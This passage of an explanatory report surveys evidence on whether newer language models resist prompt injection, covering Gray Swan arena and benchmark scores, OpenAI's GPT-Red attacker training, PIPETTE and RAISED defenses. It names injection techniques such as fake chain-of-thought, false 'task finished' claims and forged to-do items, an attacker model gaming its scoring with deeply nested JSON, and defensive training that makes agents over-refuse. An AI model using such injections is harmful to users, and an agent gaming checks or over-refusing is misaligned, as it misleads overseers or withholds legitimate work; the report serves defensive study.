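Dziemian and colleagues also checked whether more capable models were harder to hijack. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, tended to have lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31). With only 13 models, however, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no connection (*p* = 0.3).

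A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.74 to 0.29, so there could be a strong tendency for more capable models to resist better, or no tendency. The interval excludes the 0.64 that Yi and colleagues found in 2023, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measured capability differently and models from one developer are not independent. The results for these 13 models do not support Sandoval and colleagues' claim that greater capability continues to bring greater vulnerability.

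The developer seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models had lower rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training determine its resistance more than its general ability does, and note that an earlier Gray Swan competition led to the same conclusion.

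These models are roughly the same age, so the Arena's main ranking compares developers much more than generations. To find out whether newer models do better, we need to compare older and newer models from the same developer on the same attacks.

### Successive models from one developer

Such pairs are hard to find. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four developers had published by spring 2026 and found that the developers used different tests. For example, Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark, a Gray Swan attack tool and its own browser test, while OpenAI reported an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

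Even results from one testing firm may not be comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in the Arena and in 2.5% of the later replays. The Decoder reports a 4.7% failure rate for a single attempt on another Gray Swan benchmark, which used very strong attacks. Claude Opus 5 later scored 0.2% on a newer benchmark, but much of the more than twentyfold drop from 4.7% could come from the change of test.

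The newer benchmark appears in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. Anthropic had stopped using its previous benchmark because Claude models' near-perfect scores made them hard to tell apart. The replacement builds on the Arena with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. Gray Swan developed it with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes. Competition participants wrote the attacks, but Anthropic tested the Claude models itself and published the scores, so the test is only partly independent of Anthropic, whose model came first.

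The table lists the available pairs of models, with an arrow from the older model to the newer one. The two INFUSE pairs come from Nguyen, Guo and colleagues' tests of agents in a computer terminal.

| Older and newer model | Test | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% → 0.2% | 5.5% → 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% (newer model only) | 20.8% → 20.0% |
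| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Replayed Arena attacks | 45% → 16% | |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | INFUSE | 26.3% → 12.6% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | INFUSE | 17.6% → 41.9% | |

Three of the newer models did better than their older counterparts, one did about the same and one did much worse. This shows that not every new release is an improvement, but five pairs are too few to estimate how often one is, especially since they weren't chosen at random.

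### How solid the gains are

Anthropic's improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark may come from very few cases, even though it is large as a ratio. If the rate within 15 attempts is an average over the 28 scenarios, a single scenario in which Opus 4.8 always failed and Opus 5 never did would lower it by 3.6 percentage points (1/28), slightly more than the whole 3.5-point difference between the two models. The rates for one attempt may also reflect only a few successful attacks. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, 0.5% is about six successes and 0.2% is about two.

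Other tests in the same system card make chance an unlikely explanation. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5, both with reasoning on. In 14 computer-use scenarios, the rate fell from 7.14% to 0.54%. Shade had developed its coding attacks against earlier models, which may have favored Opus 5. Even so, similar results in both kinds of work make it fairly safe to conclude that Opus 5 resists injection better than Opus 4.8.

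A fair comparison uses the same reasoning setting for both models. Opus 4.8's attack success rate in the coding test was 17.44% without reasoning, so comparing that figure to the new model's rate with reasoning would make the improvement look 31-fold instead of 13-fold. Reasoning made Opus 4.8 safer in the coding test but slightly less safe in the computer-use test, where its rate was 6.21% without reasoning. In the Arena replays, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons and 35% on the one that doesn't. Reasoning may help against indirect injection in some cases, but much less reliably than it helped Grok in Cisco's conversations.

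Opus 5's gain may also come partly from recovering robustness that Opus 4.8 had lost. In a personal blog post, *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, cozypet interprets Anthropic's earlier system card as showing that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was easier to inject than Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.5 was no more robust than Sonnet 4 in a browser test by Anthropic, where attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time on both models without safeguards.

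The choice of test also affects which of Anthropic's newer models looks best. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, slightly more often than against the older Opus 4.8 (5.5%). In the Shade coding test, however, only 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, a lower rate than for Opus 5 and far lower than for Opus 4.8. A company choosing a coding agent from the Gray Swan benchmark alone would miss Sonnet 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

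On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.8 points better than GPT-5.5, a difference of less than a quarter of one scenario. This small gain is harder to explain, because OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, a model it built to generate prompt injections, and that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. The training may have worked mainly against attacks like GPT-Red's.

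The comparison may also be flawed because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include some. This can't explain why Claude models did better, because any extra safeguards would have helped the other models. But if GPT-5.5's service had a safeguard that GPT-5.6 Sol's lacked, a real improvement between the two models might not show in their scores.

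Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The other two, Terra and Luna, had attack success rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. A company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would be using a newer model that an attacker was twice as likely to hijack.

Commenting on these scores, Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The Claude results support the second claim, but the OpenAI results don't, at least on this benchmark.

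### Gemini's improvement

The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro could be partly due to how the researchers chose the attacks. After the competition, they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and two others, including Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed 344 of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model was at a disadvantage.

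This would matter most if all 344 attacks succeeded again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and all of them failed on Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving them out would then lower the older model's rate from 45% to about 37% and raise the newer one's from 16% to about 18%. Even then, the newer model would be only about half as likely to follow an attack, so the gain from one Gemini Pro model to the next is probably real for attacks of this kind.

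Google's smaller Flash-Lite models showed the opposite trend in INFUSE. INFUSE and the Arena differ in many respects, so it isn't clear whether Google put less work into protecting its small models or INFUSE tested something the Arena did not. Either way, a good result for a developer's largest model doesn't guarantee that the cheaper model a company may use will also do well.

### A tracker with a very wide range

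On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which reports how leading models perform on 17 benchmarks, one of them for indirect prompt injection. Press reports give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

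iAfrica, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the Gemini rates as the chance of compromise within 15 attacks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the Nemotron figure in the same way. The rate for Kimi comes from Fakti, which lists it beside the other three without giving the number of attempts. It is presumably also for 15.

All four models are recent, but their rates differ by a factor of about 40, so a recent model does not necessarily score low. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in July. The tracker's attacks may be harder, but they would have to be much harder to explain the gap between 5.5% and 64.7%. A company that replaced Opus 4.8 with Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have a newer model that is much easier to inject.

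Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the model on their own computers, but whoever runs it must also supply the safeguards that a closed model's vendor might have provided. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that companies in this position need to know whether the model behaves reasonably well by default. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with a rate of 94.3%, would need strong outside protection to safely read a stranger's email.

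Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Arena, while the two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates in the tracker. The size of the improvement can't be calculated directly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% is the success rate per attempt by human attackers, while Argon's 2.3% is the rate of at least one success in 15 attacks. But the chance of success in one attack can't be higher than in 15, so Argon's rate for a single attack is at most 2.3%. Together with the replayed attacks, this makes Google's largest models the clearest example of progress over several generations.

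Results from the tracker and the July benchmark may not be comparable either. According to UA.News, Claude models came close behind Gemini 4 in the tracker. Yet Opus 5's 2.0% in July was lower than Argon's 2.3%. Either Gray Swan changed the test or its settings, or the tracker's ranking leaves out Opus 5. Until Gray Swan runs the old and new models on the same attacks, a difference of a few tenths of a point between the two lists is not evidence that one model is more robust.

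Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes about them. It also works closely with the companies it ranks. Anthropic uses its attack program, and Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron still got the worst score on prompt injection.

Developers' own accounts of progress need more caution, because developers can choose which older model to compare against. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarizes Google's safety report on the model, where Google claims improved resistance to injections from all sources and better results than Gemini 3.8 Flash on every test. He considers the resistance "world class", but complains that elsewhere in the report Google switches between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison, so that Argon always wins. Someone deciding whether to upgrade needs a comparison with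 the model they already use.

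## What has made some newer models harder to inject?

Some newer models resist prompt injection better, most likely because their developers trained them to. Early training used ready-made examples of conflicting instructions. Developers now also build automated attackers that write new injections to train the model on.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's email has as much authority as the developer's system prompt. Real operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes a similar ranking for instructions. The system prompt ranks above the user's request, which ranks above outside content such as emails and web pages. When two instructions conflict, the model should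 follow the higher-ranked one.

According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts. The model learns to judge whether a lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked ones, rather than to refuse every instruction in untrusted text. Willison (2024) explains that some of those instructions are harmless and that refusing them can make the product worse. For example, if a user asks an assistant to register them for a conference, an instruction in the organizer's email to fill in a form fits the request, but an instruction to forward a security code does not.

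Models may also learn some of this ranking without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that modern training data is full of conversations in which the model obeys the system prompt and the user. Training on such data teaches a model to trust text labeled as system or user more than tool output, so newer models could become somewhat more resistant to injection.

The ranking helps only if the labels are right. When OpenClaw's harness gave every group-chat message the owner's label, all five models Zhao and colleagues tested carried out the attacker's requests. Better hierarchy training would not have prevented this, and it might make such cases worse by making the model rely more on the label.

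Hierarchy training is also hard to do well. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn in *IH-Challenge* that a model can learn to refuse too much, because refusing is an easy way to avoid following the wrong instruction. A model may also break a developer's rule because the rule is hard to follow, and training that treats this as obedience to an attacker teaches the wrong lesson. Their training set therefore uses tasks that a program can check, and an attacker model writes new conflicting instructions during training.

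With this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. This is better evidence that training works than a comparison of two releases, because little else about the model changed. But OpenAI built the training set and ran the tests, and some of the benchmarks resembled the training tasks.

### An attacker and a defender that train together

Training on a fixed collection of attacks has limited use, because the model soon learns the patterns in it and may remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company used to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) took this much further, training an attacker of the same name with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage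 of training in its recent GPT-5 models.

Reinforcement learning trains GPT-Red by making it more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a second model, the defender, such as answering a question from a user's mailbox. The training software chooses where the injection will go, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as obtaining private data. GPT-Red writes an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the text. It submits a final version when it judges the text good enough or runs out of time.

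Automated checks then reject any attack that a real outsider couldn't carry out, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it into the email and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one if it resists and still completes the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, it could earn the reward by doing nothing. Both models then update, and the next round begins.

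As the defender improves, GPT-Red stops earning rewards for its old attacks and has to find new ones. Early in training, it mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The defender reads the planted text in a search result and continues as if the reasoning were its own. This fits the research on role confusion that Willison described.

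In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a learning attacker were more resistant than those trained against a fixed one. They also found that an attacker facing only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses.

The attacker also learned to exploit the scoring. In one task, the developer's instructions required valid JSON, a strict data format, and the attacker asked for an object with so many nested levels that the defender was likely to misplace a bracket. The program counted that error as a violation, although the defender had not meaningfully followed an attacker's instruction. A defender that trains on many cases like this may get better at matching brackets but not at resisting injection.

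### OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. Practice on the target explains part of that lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks, and much better when it could try them on the target first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

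The 84% shows that GPT-Red is a strong attacker and that GPT-5.1 was weak. The results for GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, show whether OpenAI's newer models are stronger. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The table gives its failure rates on other tests, some of them calculated from the published share of attacks it resisted.

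| Attacks | Kind | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Direct | 0.05% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | Direct | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the Arena replica | Indirect | Under 4% |
| Human attacks from the Arena, replayed | Indirect | 0% |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | Indirect | 11% to nearly 50% |

GPT-5.1 failed against fake chain-of-thought attacks 94.8% of the time, so the improvement is very large. GPT-5.1 had been trained on the instruction hierarchy but not against strong automated attackers, and hierarchy training alone left it open to these attacks. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI added this kind of attack to the training, and it is hard to explain such a large improvement without that training.

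The last row shows the worst result and is probably the most informative. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some collections of tasks, and all agentic coding, from training. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to these unfamiliar attacks and tasks during training, which shows that it learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But it still failed on them far more often than on GPT-Red's direct injections. Some of those failures are grading errors, and Wallace and colleagues warn that such errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

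OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

### Why an outside test showed almost no gain

On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, and attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time. OpenAI's figure of under 4% for the Arena replica is an average over single attempts, so it is comparable to Sol's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, which was 3.1%. The two tests therefore found roughly the same level of vulnerability in Sol, although their results differ on whether it improved.

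The choice of older model may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI doesn't name the "best production model" of four months earlier, so it may not be GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the post), so GPT-5.5 may already have had much of the benefit of that training.

The type of attack also differs, since the sixfold improvement is for direct injection and Gray Swan tests indirect injection. A model could learn to protect the system prompt from a user without getting much better at ignoring a hostile email. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on both kinds of attack and reports steady gains on both, so the difference in attack type is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

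GPT-5.6 may also be better defended against familiar attacks than against new ones. It resisted every replayed human attack from the Arena, whose scenarios OpenAI's researchers knew well from measuring GPT-Red, but the newer benchmark has 28 different scenarios. The newer attacks may also be stronger, and the published results aren't enough to separate the effect of strength from that of novelty. OpenAI or Gray Swan could learn more by using GPT-Red to attack both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the 28 new scenarios. If Sol did much better than GPT-5.5, the explanation would have to be some difference between the human attacks and GPT-Red's, not the new scenarios.

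### More attacks, but a weaker defense

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of much smaller models, supports the idea that training can fit a model too closely to familiar attacks. It compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multistep agent work. It then used the successful attacks to train the model they had worked against.

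PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer against the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PISmith led only narrowly, 27.32% to 25.18%.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using one fixed set of attacks and two search programs that could revise an attack about 250 times. None of these attacks appeared in training. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates for each trained model. It includes a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which He and colleagues designed themselves. In supervised training, the model imitates recorded examples of good behavior.

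| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The evidence for these differences is weak. The largest gap, 47.5% versus 27.5%, is 19 versus 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. If the tasks are independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In the other three setups, the gap is one or two tasks. The results don't prove that a larger collection of attacks makes a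 defense worse, but they give no sign that PISmith's extra attacks helped.

The researchers also made the test hard by choosing 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already worked when Qwen3-4B had no protection, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

### Why rewordings add little

He and colleagues think that both attackers found a few tricks and kept reusing them. One trick is to claim that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A model trained on a thousand versions of the first trick may learn to ignore false claims of completion, but it learns nothing from them about forged to-do items.

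The attacker's reward encourages this repetition. PISmith and RL-Hammer write a group of candidate attacks and give each one a reward *r* of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the attacker according to

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. A positive *A* makes similar attacks more likely. If two of eight attacks work, μ is 0.25, σ is 0.43 and both successful attacks get an *A* of 1.73. One may be an old trick in new words and the other a real discovery, but the formula treats them alike. The old trick is easier to produce, so the attacker has little reason to look for another.

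The same formula shows why the defender learns little from repeated tricks. During reinforcement learning, the defender gets a reward of 1 for completing the user's task without carrying out the attack, and 0 otherwise. If it already handles a trick correctly every time, *r* and μ are both 1, so the numerator is zero and the defender learns nothing from that example, even if the wording is new.

Both attackers include measures meant to force variety, but these compare wording or individual tokens. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI described a similar problem in an account of its earlier research, writing that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

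To measure variety better, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques and had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score levelled off or fell after the early rounds, even as PISmith collected more attacks.

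PIPETTE-Red gets an additional reward for new techniques:

*r*_cov = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0 and ES, the explainability score, measures how well the known techniques explain the attack. A working attack that they explain completely earns nothing extra, while one that they only half explain earns 0.5. The software updates the list regularly, so a new trick loses its value once the attacker has used it enough. With this reward, the score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

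PIPETTE-Red also collected more successful attacks than either competitor, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, and it produced the best defense in all four setups. So a large collection isn't a disadvantage if it is varied. Variety is a plausible reason for the better results, but the collections also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has compared the variety model's judgments with human ones. He et al. don't claim that narrow attacks are the only cause.

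### The cost to ordinary work

Supervised training gave the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks the most. With no attack, the Llama model completed 40.21% of AgentDojo's user tasks before training, 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 29.90% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. Some of the supervised model's apparent resistance may therefore just be an inability to carry out the injected tasks.

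A single reward at the end of a task doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early from one that sends money to the attacker, because both get zero. He and colleagues therefore train the agent to check whether the text it has just read is meant to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. They also score each token the agent writes by comparing its probability under a prompt to ignore the injection with its probability under a prompt to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the first prompt get a bonus, and those more likely under the second get a penalty.

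When there was no attack, Llama trained with the complete method completed 41.24% of user tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 64.95%, both slightly more than before training. The gains also extended to larger models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the stronger search program's success rate on the 40 hard tasks fell from 92.5% to 10%. OpenAI had already trained that model on the instruction hierarchy, so the original 92.5% success rate is further evidence that ranking sources is not enough against a persistent attacker.

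### Copying the behavior of an uninjected model

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses a different training goal, which is for the model to respond to an injected prompt as the original model would have responded without the injection. This removes the need to define good behavior separately for every task.

The original model first invents its own tasks and tools, solves the tasks and writes injections for some of the tool outputs. The researchers record the probability that it gives to each possible next token while it solves the task without an injection. A copy of the model, the student, then sees the same material, sometimes with an injection added, and learns to give the same probabilities. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

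*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)),

where *q*(*v*) is the original model's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers all the possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

Suppose the original model, given a clean inbox, assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting the summary and 0.1 to opening another email. The student, given the same inbox with an injection, assigns 0.5 to starting the summary, 0.1 to opening another email and 0.4 to sending the attacker a message. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.53. To reduce it, the student must shift probability from sending the message back to starting the summary.

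This also addresses a failure that Dhouib and colleagues found in models with other defensive training. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The tools returned the verification code it needed, but the agent stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had included many examples in which acting on tool output was wrong and few in which it was necessary. The RAISED tasks often require the agent to act on legitimate guidance in a tool's output, so ignoring all of it doesn't work.

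The table gives results for Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. SecAlign++ is an earlier method that uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

| Benchmark and training | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defensive training | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
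| AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, no defensive training | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

Both methods stop nearly all the attacks, but RAISED reduces ordinary usefulness by only one or two percentage points, compared with seven and 16 for SecAlign++. On AgentDojo, RAISED also makes the model much more useful during an attack. The results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano are similar. RAISED cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5%, and the share of user tasks Nemotron completed when not under attack rose slightly. Nemotron's scores fell a few points on some other tool tests, including from 46.2% to 42.7% on a test of tool use in conversation.

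These are the same models before and after brief extra training, so the gains can't come from greater size or a newer generation. A developer could apply such training to an old model and make it safer than a new model without it.

But Dhouib and colleagues tested only attacks written without reference to the trained model. SecOPD, a similar method that also trains a model to copy what a teacher does without the injection, did much worse when the attacker could adapt. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecOPD 0.52% of the time on average, while the stronger search program hijacked the model on 30% of the 40 hard tasks. Some of that increase may come from the difference in tasks, but RAISED's 1% doesn't show how often it would fail against someone who keeps trying.

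## Do the gains hold against attacks the model has not met?

Most of the improvements described so far come from tests that reuse existing attacks, but real attackers can write new ones. A model with a low attack success rate on these tests may resist prompt injection in general, or only the attacks that already exist.

### How a set of attacks ages

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ended, Dziemian and colleagues turned its results into a benchmark. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. Each had worked at least once on one of the 13 models in the competition. A model released later is tested only on attacks that people developed against other models, which may or may not transfer.

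The original models therefore have a handicap, much as ChatGLM did in the weighted resilience test. Let *w* be the share of the set that people developed against the older model, *r* the share of those attacks that work when repeated, and *t* the share of the remaining attacks that work on it. The older model's attack success rate is

ASR = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*t*.

Every attack tested on a later model is transferred from another model. If the later model is exactly as easy to hijack as the older one, attacks succeed against it at a rate of about *t*, but it still appears more robust by *w*(*r* − *t*).

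For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *w* is 12.8% and the overall rate was 45%. The earlier worst-case handicap of about eight points assumed that all of its own attacks worked again, but many attacks don't work twice. Dziemian and colleagues report that at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and that the rate was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If *r* is 50%, *t* is 44% and the handicap is less than one point. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 29 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so selection explains little of that gain.

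For a very robust model, the handicap is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. Claude Opus 4.5 contributed only 44 attacks and failed on 2.5% of the set, or about 67 attacks. If half of its own 44 worked again, they account for 22 of those failures, and it failed on 1.7% of the other attacks. If all 44 worked again, it failed on 0.9% of the others. A successor no more robust than Opus 4.5 could therefore appear to have cut the failure rate by a third in the first case and by nearly two-thirds in the second.

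The set also has few hard attacks. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to hijack, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness, which other models share, to get past strong safety training.

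Few attacks succeeded against the robust models, so the 44 widely effective Opus attacks make up only 1.6% of the set. Attacks from the four models that contributed most (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and two of Amazon's Nova models) make up 45%. A new model that was vulnerable to all 44 Opus attacks but resisted every other attack would score 1.6% and appear more robust than Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan also found limited transfer in its earlier testing. Between 15% and 50% of attacks worked across different models, according to the summary of a talk by Zou (2025) in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. People attacking a new model directly would keep the attacks that work on it and drop the rest, which isn't possible when replaying earlier attacks.

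### Attacks that the developers have seen

The organizers gave each partner company the complete attack data on its own models and on the open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received all the data. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Sharing the data helps companies fix weaknesses, but it also makes the benchmark less useful for judging their next models.

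By the published counts, 957 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks came from open-weight models and 337 from Claude models, so Anthropic could have received 1,294 of them, or 48%. OpenAI could have received 1,229, or 46%. A company that trained its next model to resist only the attacks it had received would score better, but the model would be no more resistant to the rest.

The effect could be large because many attacks are nearly identical. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, which a single person submitted in 63 slightly different versions, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who trained a model to resist that template would remove a weakness from about half of the scenarios. This improvement is real, but it would not hinder an attacker who used a different template.

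Nobody has shown that a company trained on the attacks it received. Google is not among the partners the paper names, so it may not have received any, and the data may have played no part in Gemini 3 Pro's improvement. Gray Swan could test for an effect of such training by scoring Anthropic's newest model separately on the attacks Anthropic received and the 1,385 it did not, after removing near-copies of the first group from the second. About equal improvement on both groups would be good evidence of general resistance.

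### Which attacks produced the July and December scores

The scores that Anthropic published in July 2026 come from a different set than the 2,679 attacks. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and TechFeed both give its size as 1,130 attacks, which matches the newer Gray Swan benchmark. For that benchmark, Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many models. This reduces the handicap of any one older model and probably raises the share of attacks that exploit basic weaknesses. The drawback is that it leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which a criminal could still use to hijack that model.

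The comparison may still put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 5 was new in July, so it probably faced only attacks developed against other models. If participants had developed some of those attacks against Opus 4.8, part of the difference between 5.5% and 2.0% could come from selecting attacks that worked on Opus 4.8.

The December scores are harder to trace. A 2 December entry in the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0" and gives new results for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The other December scores appear in the same ranking, so they probably come from the same version, but the entry doesn't confirm this or specify whether version 2.0 contains the July attacks.

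In July, according to Schneier on Security, the most robust model not made by Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. In December, iAfrica put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3%. The two figures can be compared only if Gray Swan used the same attacks both times. If it did, Google overtook Muse Spark by a wide margin in less than five months.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) says that Anthropic and Google still replay a fixed set of attacks from the original competition in their own reports. A near-zero success rate for those attacks is now weak evidence of robustness. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human Arena attacks that OpenAI replayed but did much worse on the July benchmark.

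### New rounds of the competition

Gray Swan tries to keep its tests current by keeping the benchmark items private, so that they stay out of training data, and by holding new competitions. Dziemian and colleagues promised to try for quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. By December 2026, Gray Swan had held 19 challenges in a little over two years, some of them on jailbreaks instead of prompt injection.

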